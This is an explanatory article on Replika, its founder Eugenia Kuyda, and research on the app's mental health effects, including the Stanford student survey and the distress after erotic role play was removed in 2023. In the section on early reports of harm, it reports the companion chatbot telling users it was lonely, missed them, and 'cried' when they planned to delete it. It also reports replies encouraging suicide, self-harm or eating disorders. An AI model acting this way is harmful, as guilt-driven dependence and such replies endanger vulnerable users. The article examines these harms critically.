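# Eugenia Kuyda and research on Replika's effects on users' mental health

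## Replika, Kuyda and the first studies of users

Replika is a chatbot app in which a user creates an artificial companion and talks to it. The company Luka launched it in 2017 under its founder, Eugenia Kuyda. It is one of the best-known AI companions, which are chatbots designed for lasting social relationships rather than tasks such as booking a table. Kuyda has cited academic research as evidence that Replika reduces loneliness and suicidal thoughts. Other research has linked the app to distress, especially after Luka removed its sexual conversation feature in February 2023. How well these studies support claims about mental health depends on who took part, what the researchers measured and what they compared it with.

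### The app and its founder

Before the first chat, a new user answers questions about friendship and AI. In *Replika is building your next friend*, a Masters of Scale podcast interview from her time as chief executive, Kuyda explained that someone afraid of AI needs a more careful approach than someone keen to try it. The user then gives the companion a name, gender, appearance and, if they like, a backstory, and talks to it by text, voice or video.

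Basic conversation is free. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) lists subscriptions at $19.99 a month, $69.96 a year or $299.99 for life. Subscribers can choose whether the companion is a friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor, and they get extras such as voice calls and virtual reality. Users can separately buy changes to its looks, personality and knowledge. Fortune (2024) reported in June 2024 that the app had 2 million users, of whom 500,000 paid. Luka's figure of 30 million counts everyone who has signed up since 2017.

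Kuyda worked as a journalist in Moscow before she moved into technology. In 2015 a car struck and killed her best friend, Roman, and she used his old text messages to build a chatbot that wrote like him. Strangers who tried it confided in it, which gave her the idea of an AI friend for anyone.

Kuyda was Replika's chief executive until early 2025, when she stepped down to found Wabi, which makes what it calls a personal software platform. Dmytro Klochko has led Replika since then. Kuyda stayed on as an adviser, according to a profile and interview by the German reporter Tasnim Rödder, *AI Can’t Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One*.

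### How researchers reached the users

Because Luka holds the accounts and the conversations, researchers who want to study Replika users have to work from the company's records or go where users gather in public, which has mostly meant Reddit, and its forum r/Replika in particular. For the Stanford survey of students, *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), Maples, Cerit and colleagues emailed people on a list of app users. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues recruited 101 participants for one of their surveys by posting it in four Replika forums on Reddit. *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of what people discuss in AI companion communities, also draws on Reddit.

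Either route can produce selection bias, which occurs when the people studied differ systematically from the people the conclusion is about. Suppose 1,000 people try the app and it helps 100 of them. Half of those 100 write a review, and so does one in ten of the other 900. That makes 140 reviews, 50 of them from people the app helped. A reader of the reviews would conclude that the app helps about 36 percent of its users, when the true figure is 10 percent. The bias can also make the app look less helpful than it is, for instance in a forum where people go to complain.

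A sample of this kind can still be useful. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that their Replika users do not represent the general population, and they count this as a strength because they want to understand an unusual group closely. But a finding about forum members does not by itself support a claim about users in general.

Harvard's work on Replika began with contact with the company's management. In November 2022, Harvard Business School published *Replika AI: Monetizing a Chatbot*, a teaching case by Julian De Freitas, of the school's marketing unit, and Nicole Tempest Keller. A teaching case describes a real business decision for students to debate in class and does not test a hypothesis. In this one, students take Kuyda's position in early 2018, a year after the launch, when she had to decide how the app would make money.

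In later papers, De Freitas and his co-authors cite the case for its description of typical users as people who want to be more social, have few friends offline, live in small towns or are going through a hard time. They also cite it for the figure that roughly half of Replika's users are in a romantic relationship with their companion. But Kuyda told Rödder in 2025 that, as far as the company knew, only a small number used it that way.

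Besides the case, another link was an interview with Replika's chief executive and her investors. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) write in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that it inspired their research question. All of the interviewees suggested that people use the app because they are lonely and that it makes them less lonely. A company's hypothesis is as good as any other if it is tested properly, and this team ran controlled experiments. Their data on real conversations came from a different app, Cleverbot.

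### Early reports of benefit

Ta, Griffith and colleagues (2020) published the first study of everyday support from Replika, *User Experiences of Social Support From Companion Chatbots in Everyday Contexts*. They downloaded all 4,434 written reviews of the app from Google's app store, so they did not need the company's help. They read the reviews by hand and kept the 1,854 that mentioned at least one of the five kinds of social support in an existing scheme: companionship, emotional support (care and sympathy), informational support (advice), appraisal support (feedback on one's abilities and worth) and tangible support (goods and services). They then sorted these reviews into themes.

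In spring 2019 the same team recruited 66 Replika users through Facebook and Reddit for an unpaid online survey. The respondents were 17 to 68 years old, and a little over half were men. The team analyzed their answers to two open questions, one about what they liked about talking to their Replika and one about whether it had affected them. The team could count one review or answer under several themes.

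| Theme | Reviews (1,854) | Survey (66 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Companionship | 77.1% | 65.2% |
| Emotional support | 44.6% | 48.5% |
| Informational support | 15.6% | 9.1% |
| Appraisal support | 9.3% | 19.7% |
| Negative experiences | 5.4% | theme did not appear |
| No impact, or unsure | theme did not appear | 34.8% |

Some respondents described large changes. A 57-year-old woman wrote, "I blossomed after I met my Replika," and another respondent said she now dared to drive in town traffic. Ta and colleagues concluded that chatbots may be a promising source of everyday support, especially companionship.

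The percentages in the left-hand column are shares of only the reviews that passed a filter for mentioning support. As a share of all 4,434 reviews, companionship falls from 77 percent to about 32 percent. The 5.4 percent for negative experiences leaves out any complaints in the 2,580 reviews that the team set aside, so it is not an overall complaint rate.

The right-hand column has a different weakness, because one of its two questions asked what people liked and neither asked what they disliked. Even so, 23 of the 66 respondents said Replika had made no difference to them or that they were unsure whether it had. The reviews contained nothing like this. Ta and colleagues suggest selection bias as one explanation, since people who find an app pleasant but not especially useful have little reason to review it. They add that satisfied users may have been more willing to take part in both halves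 of the study, and that some app-store reviews may be fake.

A companion paper, *Assessing the Topics and Motivating Factors Behind Human-Social Chatbot Interactions* (Ta-Johnson, Boatfield and colleagues, 2022), examined why the same 66 people had first tried Replika and what they talked about with it. It recorded motives and topics, not effects, though it is sometimes cited alongside the 2020 study as evidence of benefit. Of 59 usable answers about motive, 27 mentioned general interest or boredom, 19 an interest in AI, 14 loneliness and 5 mental health problems. That fits poorly with Kuyda and her investors' account at Harvard that loneliness brings people to the app. The sample is too small to settle the matter, and people who came out of curiosity may have stayed for company. Ta-Johnson and colleagues note that they did not ask why anyone continued.

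### Early reports of harm

For a 2022 conference paper, Xie and Pentina interviewed 14 Replika users in depth. They found that people who are in distress and lack human company can become attached to the chatbot if they feel that it supports them emotionally. They worried that this attachment might turn into dependence.

Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022), in *Too human and not human enough*, looked for that dependence in r/Replika. They searched every post from the forum's start in 2017 to April 2021 for mental health terms such as "depressed", "lonely", "therapist" and "suicidal". After removing duplicates, empty posts and off-topic posts, they had 582 posts from 500 usernames. They used grounded theory, in which researchers label what happens in each text, repeatedly compare the labels, and build categories from the material instead of starting with a theory to test.

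Negative experiences appeared in 218 posts and positive ones in 144, with some containing both. Several people who described themselves as suicidal wrote that talking to Replika had helped them a great deal, and one called it a "lifeline". Users mostly credited the companionship for this and seldom the app's mental health tools.

Laestadius and colleagues argue that the harms grew out of the same closeness. They call the pattern emotional dependence, an excessive attachment that a person keeps up even though it is hurting them. It differs from ordinary overuse of a phone or a game because users took on the chatbot's perspective. Replika told them that it was lonely and missed them, and they felt guilty. One user pictured their Replika sitting by the phone, waiting. Another wrote that their Replika "began to cry" when they said they planned to delete it. This user eventually deleted it, but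 asked the forum how to deal with the guilt.

Users' dependence on Replika made its failures more serious. Users posted screenshots in which the app had encouraged suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Some readers found these funny, but such replies were a serious matter for a person in crisis with nobody else to turn to. Changes by the company also distressed users, as they would on a much larger scale in 2023. According to users, Luka moved many free features into the paid version in late 2020. People who could not afford it wrote of losing a friend or partner, and a few mentioned self-harm.

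The study establishes that some users suffered serious harm of a recognizable kind, and it gives a plausible account of how that happened. Its count of 218 posts on harm and 144 on benefit does not show that Replika harms more people than it helps. The search terms were mostly words for illness, loneliness and crisis, and people in trouble may post more than people who are content. At least 220 of the 582 posts fell into neither category. The posts also do not show cause and effect, since most describe a single point in time and lonely users generally said they had been lonely before they found the app.

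The apparent conflict with Ta and colleagues is partly due to the different sources, since app-store reviews that mention support will naturally differ from forum posts that mention mental illness. Replika had also changed. Laestadius and colleagues note that the earlier data came from spring 2019, before Luka made Replika more immersive and more focused on mental health, and moved features that had been free into the paid version.

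### What each kind of evidence can show

None of these early studies could show whether Replika changed anyone's mental health, because that requires comparing users' mental health with what it would have been without the app. Later research on Replika has used four designs that approximate this comparison to varying degrees.

A self-report survey, which records what people say about themselves without an outside measure of the outcome, makes no such comparison. If 60 of 100 users write that Replika made them less lonely, then 60 people believe it did, and their answers may explain how. But some of them may also have changed jobs or made a friend that year, and the survey cannot separate the app's effect from the effects of such changes.

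*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compared Reddit users' posts from before and after their first appearance in a Replika forum, a method that does not depend on memory. It covered 3,451 users who had written phrases such as "my Replika", and included everything each of them had posted in the year before and the year after that date. A drop in talk of loneliness after that date would not prove that the app helped, because people may join such a forum at a low point, and low points often pass by themselves. The design is stronger when an event affects all users on a day that none of them chose, as the 2023 removal did.

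In a vignette experiment, researchers randomly assign people to imagine different situations. Half of 200 participants might imagine that their companion has turned cold after an update, while the rest imagine an update that changes nothing, and all of them rate how upset they would be. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference in the ratings can be attributed to the situation rather than to differences between the groups. But the ratings are predictions, and people predict their feelings badly. In their loneliness experiments, De Freitas and colleagues found that participants underestimated how much a chat with an AI companion would help them.

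The most direct test is a trial with a control group, which separates the effect of a treatment from other changes by including comparable people who don't receive it. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) ran such a trial with Replika in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They recruited 183 people through Prolific, an online panel of paid research participants, and randomly assigned them to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants completed questionnaires on loneliness and social health four times. The chatbot had no significant overall effect, good or bad, on either.

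Within the Replika group, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. This finding is a correlation, because participants were not randomly assigned to see the chatbot in a particular way. The main measure of impact counted distance from neutral in either direction, so a "greater" impact could be helpful or harmful.

The trial addresses the bias that arises when people choose the app for themselves, but its participants had not sought out a companion, and ten minutes a day on instruction is a weak version of what devoted users do. Its outcomes were still self-reported. Its result also seems to conflict with that of De Freitas and colleagues, whose experiments found that AI companions reduced loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and did so repeatedly over a week. The two results may be compatible,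 because De Freitas and colleagues measured how lonely people felt just before and just after a conversation, whereas Guingrich and Graziano asked about loneliness in people's lives over three weeks. A conversation can briefly improve someone's mood without making them less lonely weeks later.

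## The Stanford survey of 1,006 student users

The study Kuyda has promoted on podcasts is a self-report survey with no control group. Maples and colleagues, three graduate students and a professor at Stanford's school of education, published it in *npj Mental Health Research* in January 2024. They collected the answers in late 2021, more than a year before Luka removed the sexual conversation feature.

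### How the survey worked

Participants had to be students aged 18 or older who had used Replika for more than a month. The team recruited them at random by email from a list of app users. About three quarters of the 1,006 participants lived in the United States. The survey took 40 to 60 minutes, and participants received a $20 gift card when they finished.

Participants filled in two established questionnaires, the De Jong Gierveld Loneliness Scale and the Interpersonal Support Evaluation List, which measures how much support people believe they have from others. The survey also had 13 optional open questions about their lives, their beliefs about Replika, their connection with it and what they thought had come of using it.

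To turn the written answers into numbers, the researchers labeled them with codes for recurring themes. They started with about 100 codes and cut them to 50 and then 30, testing each version on another batch of participants before coding everyone. For each of the 21 codes in the article, agreement between coders was above 80 percent in a check on 35 more participants.

That check is weak for rare codes. Only 3 percent of participants credited Replika with preventing their suicide, so a random batch of 35 would contain about one such person on average, and about a third of batches would contain none. Two coders could disagree about the only relevant case and still agree on 34 of 35 participants, or 97 percent.

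Replika combined conversation generated by OpenAI's GPT-3 language model with scripted material, including fixed sequences of questions about users' lives. Clinical psychologists from the University of California, Berkeley had written scripts for common therapeutic exchanges, and Luka had expanded these into a library of 10,000 phrases. When a user typed words connected with depression, suicide or abuse, the app immediately referred them to a crisis line. The article's title mentions only "GPT3-enabled chatbots", but generated replies, a psychologist's script or a hotline number could each have helped a student in crisis, and the survey cannot separate their effects.

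### What the students reported

Ninety percent of participants counted as lonely on the loneliness scale, and 43 percent as severely or very severely lonely. Yet 90 percent also had medium or high scores for perceived support, so at least 80 percent were lonely but felt reasonably well supported. Maples and colleagues suggest that Replika may have added to the support some users felt. But they measured loneliness and support only once, after participants had used Replika for at least a month, so they had no earlier scores for comparison.

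Maples and colleagues contrast the 90 percent with 53 percent in earlier research on US students. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of the field, presents this gap as a sign that AI companions may be a lifeline for students in acute distress. The gap would also appear if lonely students were more likely to download Replika, if using it made students lonelier, or if lonely users were more willing to spend an hour on a survey. Maples and colleagues write that they do not know whether loneliness first drew participants to the app.

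The team identified four kinds of benefit in the open-ended answers, called them outcomes, and ranked them roughly from weakest to strongest. A participant could report several.

| Outcome | What participants described | Share of 1,006 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A friend or companion who is always available, does not judge and is good to talk to | 49.8% (501 people) |
| 2 | Conversations that worked like therapy | 18.1% |
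| 3 | Positive changes in how they act or think, such as handling stress better | 23.6% |
| 4 | Replika helped keep them from attempting suicide | 3.0% (30 people) |
| None | No positive outcome | 36.7% |

In total, 637 participants, or 63.3 percent, reported at least one outcome. This figure is easy to misread as a measure of improved mental health, because Outcome 1 mostly describes a way of using Replika. Many people in that category also mentioned feeling less anxious, but an answer could qualify just by praising the app for not judging. Outcome 1 was the only outcome for 272 people. The other 365 who reported an outcome, or 36 percent of the sample, described something like therapy, a change in their lives or an averted suicide attempt.

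The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* describes a study of US college students in which 63 percent reported reductions in loneliness or anxiety. The number appears to come from this survey. If so, the description is wrong, because the 63 percent includes people who reported neither reduction, and a quarter of the participants lived outside the United States.

The researchers also examined whether Replika encouraged human contact, which they call stimulation, or replaced it, which they call displacement. Among the 976 participants outside Outcome 4, 23 percent described stimulation, 8 percent described displacement and 69 percent did not report either. The ratio of almost three to one in favor of stimulation therefore reflects less than a third of the group. Both answers were more common among the 30 people in Outcome 4, where 37 percent described stimulation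 and 13 percent described displacement.

Few participants complained. One felt dependent on Replika for their mental health, two disliked its sexual conversations, and five said paid upgrades could make its mental health support less accessible. Maples and colleagues found no clear pattern of harm, but all four of their outcomes are benefits, and they had no matching categories for people who felt worse.

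*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a more recent survey about people who use AI chatbots for emotional support, avoids this imbalance. Researchers gave participants a list of twelve things that might follow a conversation, from feeling calmer or contacting a trusted person to having stronger urges toward suicide or self-harm. Participants could also rate their experiences overall as helpful, limited or harmful.

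### The 30 users who credited Replika with preventing suicide

The 30 participants in Outcome 4 brought up suicide without any question suggesting it, so the survey's wording is unlikely to have led them to do so. One wrote that Replika had almost certainly been "solely responsible for me not taking my own life" on at least one occasion.

The article is inconsistent about what these people reported. According to the abstract, Replika "halted their suicidal ideation", which would mean they stopped having thoughts of suicide. According to the results section, Replika stopped them from attempting suicide. A person can decide against an attempt and still have suicidal thoughts later, and the participant who mentioned possibly more than one occasion may have done so. That participant's answer fits the results section better than the abstract. Outsiders cannot check the other answers because the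 data are not public.

Of the 30, 7 (23 percent) reported feelings of depression, compared with 59 of the other 976 (6 percent). A gap at least this large would be unlikely if the groups did not really differ (p ≈ 0.002 by an exact test, which suits such small counts). But the methods section lists no depression questionnaire, so the figures seem to count people who mentioned depression in their answers, and people who write openly about suicide may also write more openly about depression. Maples and colleagues interpret the 7 percent rate in the whole sample as a sign that most participants were lonely but not depressed, but counting only those who mentioned depression would make that rate an underestimate.

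Some of the other differences between the groups follow from how the researchers defined the groups. The article reports that the 30 were much more likely to experience all four outcomes, but none of the other 976 could have experienced all four, because anyone with Outcome 4 was in the group of 30. Describing Replika as something like therapy is a fairer comparison, since anyone in either group could do so. Fourteen of the 30 (47 percent) did, compared with about 17 percent of the others.

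The 30 were also more likely to see Replika as humanlike and as an intelligence. This is only a correlation, like the similar finding in Guingrich and Graziano's trial. Seeing Replika this way may have increased its effect on them, or a strong experience with it may have changed how they saw it.

In the comparison of whether users believed Replika was an intelligence they respected, the article reports t(1004) = 2.22 and p = 0.013. That p is for a one-tailed test, but the methods section specifies two-tailed tests, which would give about 0.027. Here t is the gap between the two groups relative to the random variation in the data, and p is the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no real difference. A two-tailed test counts gaps in either direction, while a one-tailed test counts only one direction, so its p is half as large.

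This is still below the team's threshold of 0.05, so the error weakens the result but does not overturn it. The weakening matters especially because the article reports about nine such comparisons and the methods section mentions no adjustment for their number. With nine independent tests at that threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 37 percent.

### Why 3 percent is not a success rate

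Thirty of 1,006 participants is 3.0 percent. If the participants were a random sample from a larger group, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 2.1 to 4.2 percent. This interval accounts for chance in who ends up in a sample, but not for selection bias or for people who misjudge what helped them.

To calculate a success rate, we would need to know how many participants were suicidal while they used Replika, which Maples and colleagues did not establish. If 60 participants had been close to an attempt, the 30 would be half of them; if 300 had been, a tenth. The number who felt that Replika had saved them could also be higher than 30, because the researchers didn't ask and some participants may not have mentioned it. The researchers also did not establish how many people became more suicidal while using the app, so they could not weigh lives saved against harm done.

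The survey also cannot show what would have happened without Replika. Most people who think about suicide do not go on to attempt it, and a crisis that passed while someone was using Replika might have passed anyway. Some or all of the 30 may still be right that Replika made the difference.

People also tend to leave out context when they repeat the finding. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a 2026 review, gives the figure as 3 percent of "Replika users", although every participant was a student who had used the app for more than a month.

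### Who could answer the survey

The one-month rule excluded people who soon quit Replika, including those who left because it upset them. Former users who had stayed longer may have been less likely to open an email about the app or spend an hour answering questions. The article does not state how many people were invited, so readers cannot calculate the response rate. The survey's findings on suicide necessarily exclude anyone who died.

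Maples and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They write that, because of selection bias in survey responses and possible contrary evidence, researchers need to study the positive findings further before concluding whether such chatbots work. Elsewhere they go further and conjecture that apps like Replika may make a decisive difference to lonely and suicidal students.

Luka's role in recruitment is also unclear. In May 2024, 404 Media's *AI Chatbot Credited With Preventing Suicide. Should It Be?* described a notice that a user had received directly from Replika and posted on Reddit. It invited the user to join "an amazing study about humans and artificial intelligence". If this was the invitation to the Stanford survey, the company helped to recruit the participants, and the enthusiastic wording may have appealed most to people who already liked the app.

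### Funding, interests and criticism

Just over three weeks after the article was published, Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Author Correction*, added a missing acknowledgement of funding from a seed grant program at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. The correction did not list Luka as a funder or change any results.

404 Media mainly criticized the article for passing over years of reports that Replika had contributed to mental health crises. Some of those reports concerned events in 2023, which the survey could not have captured but the authors could have discussed before publication in 2024. Other evidence predated the survey, including all the Reddit posts that Laestadius and colleagues analyzed. The Stanford article mentions accusations that chatbots have promoted suicidal thoughts, but its example concerns a chatbot other than Replika.

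404 Media also pointed out that the app had changed greatly since 2021. When Luka announced the study on Reddit, one user replied that Replika might have been helpful in 2021 but had since become harmful. A company can replace a product's language model, scripts and safety filters without changing its name, so results from an old version may not apply to a new one.

Maples, the lead author, is also chief executive of Atypical AI, an educational technology company. She did not respond to 404 Media's requests for comment. The company became part of a formal dispute in November 2025, when Julia Zimmerman and Alejandro Ruiz of the University of Vermont published a response to the study in the same journal, alongside a reply from the Stanford team.

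Zimmerman and Ruiz argued that the article left out how Luka had marketed Replika and how people used it. Many users come to the app for romance or sex, and readers who do not know this may assume the findings apply equally to a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. Zimmerman said in a notice from her research group, SOCKS (*Dr. Julia Zimmerman Response Featured in npj Mental Health Research*), that the team's apparent willingness to accept Replika's own narrative seriously undermined the usefulness of the results.

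Zimmerman and Ruiz later reproduced the Stanford team's reply, without its abstract, on their blog The Luddite in *A reply to Maples et al.'s reply to our reply* (2026), a post openly hostile to Maples. The Stanford team said in the reply that they had deliberately kept to peer-reviewed research and their own data, and that marketing could not reliably show who used the app at the time. They considered their sample balanced, at 50 percent male, 37 percent female and 13 percent other. They also noted that ChatGPT did not exist when they ran the survey.

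The gender figures do not resolve the criticism because they do not show why the participants used Replika. A description of the app's romantic side would have helped readers judge how widely the results apply. But the omission does not affect the count of 30, and a student who used Replika for romance could still have found it helpful in a crisis.

The Stanford team wrote that they had communicated with Replika only to get information that their university's ethics board required about the app's mental health programming. This is hard to reconcile with the invitation that 404 Media described, unless the invitation was for another study. The article does not explain how the team obtained its list of users.

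The reply described Atypical AI as an educational assessment company that Maples founded in 2023, with no financial or intellectual property connection to the research. According to The Luddite, the reply nevertheless declared Maples's link to the company. Ruiz objected that the company also offers personalized AI tutoring, so a study showing that chatbots help students could be useful to it. Maples founded the company after the team had collected its data but before the article appeared. The connection is indirect, since Atypical AI does not sell AI companions, but readers could reasonably expect to know about it.

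Ruiz wrote that he had asked Maples for the data in February 2024 and received no answer, although her article states that they are available on reasonable request. He also quoted an interview in which Maples said that her work "has proven that AI companions can halt suicidal ideation". A survey without a comparison group cannot prove this, and her own article is much more cautious.

### Later evidence on suicidal language

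Research published since then is less favorable. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, the before-and-after study of Reddit posts, matched 1,984 Replika users with people who had posted similarly beforehand. The three comparison groups were users of general chatbots such as ChatGPT, users of voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who had not posted about AI assistants. The researchers then used software to estimate what share of each person's posts contained language typical of suicidal thoughts or loneliness.

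Suicidal language and language about loneliness both increased among the Replika users relative to all three matched groups. On average, suicidal language was 28 to 52 percent more common than in those groups, and language about loneliness was 63 to 106 percent more common. These results are compatible with the 30 students' reports, because an app can help some people through a crisis while the average user gets no better or gets worse.

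Unlike the Stanford survey, the Reddit study had comparison groups. But its participants had chosen to use Replika, and the software classified their words without establishing whether they were suicidal. The researchers identified users from posts written between January 2023 and February 2025. Luka removed the sexual conversation feature near the start of that period, so some of the increase may reflect users' distress at how their companion had changed.

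## Distress after the 2023 change to the app

On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to immediately stop processing Italian users' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content through Replika. De Freitas and colleagues, who studied the aftermath in detail in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, report that Luka had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. Luka tightened its age checks and removed erotic role play (ERP), a sexual conversation feature available only to subscribers. It made these changes worldwide and without warning users.

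### Seven weeks without erotic role play

Companions that used to return a user's advances now answered with lines like "let's change the subject". In the March 2023 Reuters report *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*, Tong described Travis Butterworth, a 47-year-old leatherworker who had "married" his companion, Lily Rose, in the app. He called her "a shell of her former self" and did not know how to tell the people around him that he was grieving. Another user said it felt as if the company had "lobotomized" his Replika.

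Moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. Users did not know why their companions had changed or how long the change would last. Some people on the free version, which had never included erotic roleplay, also wrote that their Replika's personality had changed.

On March 24, Luka let everyone who had signed up before February 1 go back to the earlier version of the app, which included erotic roleplay. Kuyda said the only way to make up for the loss was to give these users "their partners back exactly the way they were".

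Accounts differ on why Luka removed the feature. De Freitas and colleagues describe the removal as a response to the Italian order. Kuyda told Tong that it had nothing to do with the order or investor pressure, and that she wanted to set safety standards and limit the app to "PG-13 romance". The host of the Masters of Scale interview attributed it to users' complaints about chatbots sending them sexual messages unprompted. The timing matters more than the motive for research on the effects, because De Freitas and colleagues date both the order and the update to February 3 and so cannot separate reactions to the lost feature from reactions to the news from Italy.

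### When the companion seems to be someone else

De Freitas and colleagues attribute the distress to identity discontinuity, a user's sense that the companion is no longer the same one after a change. The user can still talk to it but feels that the original companion is gone.

The idea comes from research on how people decide whether someone is still the same person. People are more likely to think someone has become a different person after a change in moral character or personality than after a loss of memories, and they judge relatives with neurodegenerative diseases in a similar way. Changes that affect a relationship have an especially strong effect. By this reasoning, a companion that suddenly rejects affection would seem like a different one even if it remembered everything.

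Ru (2026), in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, proposes that when users judge whether an AI is still the same after an update, they give some features more weight than others rather than simply counting how many survive. One user may care most about a familiar voice and another about shared memories. Ru's theory concerns robots with bodies, and nobody has tested it as a whole. But it fits one of De Freitas and colleagues' supplementary experiments, in which participants saw the removal of ERP as a greater break in identity than the removal of facial expressions.

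### Closeness and expected grief

The preprint by De Freitas and colleagues reports five main studies. In 2026 the same four researchers published *Mourning the loss of AI companions* in *Nature Human Behaviour*, apparently the final version of the preprint. The numbers below come from the preprint and may differ from those in the published version.

In Study 1, 101 Replika users from Reddit rated eight relationships, including those with a colleague, a close friend, a close family member, an app they often used and their Replika. They rated how much they could count on each one and how satisfied they were with it, and showed how close they felt by choosing from seven pictures of two circles that overlapped to different degrees. Replika scored higher than everything except the family member on all three measures.

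In the abstract, De Freitas and colleagues write that users feel closer to Replika than to their "best human friend", but the survey asked about a close friend, not necessarily the best one. The result also depends on how strong those friendships were. Participants felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, and the team suggests they may be more reclusive than most people. They were also unusually committed customers, since 72 percent had a monthly subscription, whereas Luka told Reuters in March 2023 that 250,000 of its 2 million users paid, or about one in eight.

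Replika's chief executive helped the team recruit 120 users for Study 2 through the company's official Reddit forum and Discord channel. Participants imagined that their Replika, their pet and five other things had ceased to exist. They rated, on a 100-point scale, how much they would mourn each one and whether life would have less meaning. Expected mourning averaged 64 for Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favorite brand. Replika also scored higher than participants' favorite app, car, voice assistant and game character.

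The team also asked about disappointment, in case people used the mourning questions to express ordinary frustration. Participants expected losing Replika to disappoint them about as much as losing their favorite app (75 points each), but they expected to mourn Replika more. This suggests that the mourning questions measured more than annoyance at losing a useful product. However, the answers were predictions from people interested enough to follow Replika's official channels.

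### What users wrote on Reddit

Study 3 examined the real event. The team collected 12,793 posts that 3,784 users wrote in January and February 2023, from every Reddit forum with "replika" in its name. Software classified each post as positive, negative or neutral. The team also searched the posts for expressions linked to mental health problems, such as "PTSD", "I want to die" and "I feel alone".

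| | January 1 to February 2 | February 3 to 28 |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 (25% of posts) | 141 (38%) |
| Positive posts per day | 24 (26%) | 60 (16%) |
| Posts with mental health terms, total | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts with the word "refund", total | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The shares are a fairer measure than the counts because the forums became four times as busy, so the number of negative posts would have risen even if the general mood had not changed. The number of negative posts per day rose sixfold, but their share rose by only about half. Posts with mental health terms became almost 16 times as numerous, and their share rose fivefold. Had their share stayed the same, there would have been about 13 of them after the update instead of 63.

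Even the fivefold increase is imprecise, because it rests on four posts from before the update. Treating every post as independent gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly twofold to fourteenfold. The uncertainty is greater than that, since one person can write several posts. The share can also rise without anyone's mental health getting worse, if unhappy users start posting and contented users stay quiet.

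De Freitas and colleagues found that the average daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after the removal of ERP. The share fell by 1 point over the same weeks of 2022, and by 4 points after an unrelated Replika update in June 2023. The increase was therefore not a seasonal pattern or a routine reaction to updates.

Two of the researchers also read samples by hand. Of 100 posts that the software had classified as sad, 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 60 linked it to changes in the user's Replika. In a check of 100 posts about serious mental health effects, 34 explicitly mentioned mental health struggles and 32 linked them to the changes. These 100 posts cannot all have come from the search for mental health terms, which found only 67. Other users were angry as customers. After the update, posts containing the word "refund" were five times as common as posts containing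 a mental health term.

### Imagined updates

For Study 4, the team recruited users of various AI companions through Prolific and randomly assigned them to imagine different updates. The analysis included 320 of them. Some imagined that their companion had not changed. Others imagined that it had turned cold, lost interest in deep conversations and rejected their attempts to spend time together. Half of each group also read that the company would let them return to the original companion.

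Study 5 tested whether improvements could cause a similar reaction. Its 302 participants imagined no change, a companion that understood language better, or one that could talk to thousands of people and be in love with hundreds of them at once.

| Imagined update | Average mourning (100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Study 4: no change | 8 |
| Study 4: no change, with an option to go back | 16 |
| Study 4: companion turns cold | 51 |
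| Study 4: companion turns cold, with an option to go back | 39 |
| Study 5: no change | 14 |
| Study 5: better understanding of language | 21 |
| Study 5: talks to and loves many other users | 40 |

When the companion turned cold, the option to go back reduced mourning by 12 points, a little over a quarter of the gap in mourning between a cold companion and an unchanged one. But the option increased mourning among people whose companion had not changed. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that it may have made them suspect a hidden difference.

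The team also concluded that the cold companion caused mourning by making people feel they had lost the original, but the evidence for this explanation is weaker. The researchers randomly assigned the updates but not the sense of identity discontinuity, and participants rated discontinuity and mourning on the same page. Someone who was upset may have given both high ratings.

After seeing the data, the researchers also changed their explanation of how the option to go back affected people. In a plan registered beforehand, they had expected it to comfort people who already felt that the original companion was gone. The results suggested that it made people less likely to feel this in the first place. The new explanation may be right, but it needs to be tested in a new experiment.

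In Study 5, an improvement in the app's understanding of language raised mourning from 14 to 21, even though participants agreed that the app had become more capable. This is modest evidence that a real improvement can feel like a loss. The higher figure of 40 is weaker evidence of this, because it was a response to news that few people would welcome, that their partner loved more than 600 others.

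### Whether the update harmed mental health

In the abstract, De Freitas and colleagues write that the removal triggered "mourning and deteriorated mental health". They acknowledge that the Reddit posts cannot establish causation and turn to the experiments for that. But participants in the experiments only imagined a loss and differed from the people in the Replika forums. Most participants in Study 4 saw their companion as a friend and did not have a subscription.

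Convincing evidence shows that the removal distressed many forum members. Negative posts increased when the feature disappeared but not in the comparison periods, and many users themselves blamed the removal. How common this distress was among all users is unknown.

The claim about mental health has less support. Studies 2, 4 and 5 included no measure of depression, anxiety or suicidal thoughts, although the team writes of a "negative mental health impact" when discussing Study 4. The team looked for mental health problems only in Study 3, using what people wrote. None of the five studies measured diagnosed illness. People can grieve deeply for a companion without becoming ill, and a few may become seriously ill but never post about it.

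### Kuyda's explanation

In the Masters of Scale interview, Kuyda said that language models were advancing so fast that Luka had to do its safety work quickly too, and that some of the updates were "maybe a little bit too robust". She also blamed how suddenly the changes came, saying that if her husband became five times smarter overnight, she would want her regular husband back. She spoke by phone with hundreds of users about their distress, and Luka added a version history so that people could return to the model they had when they signed up. The host said that Luka had not anticipated the backlash.

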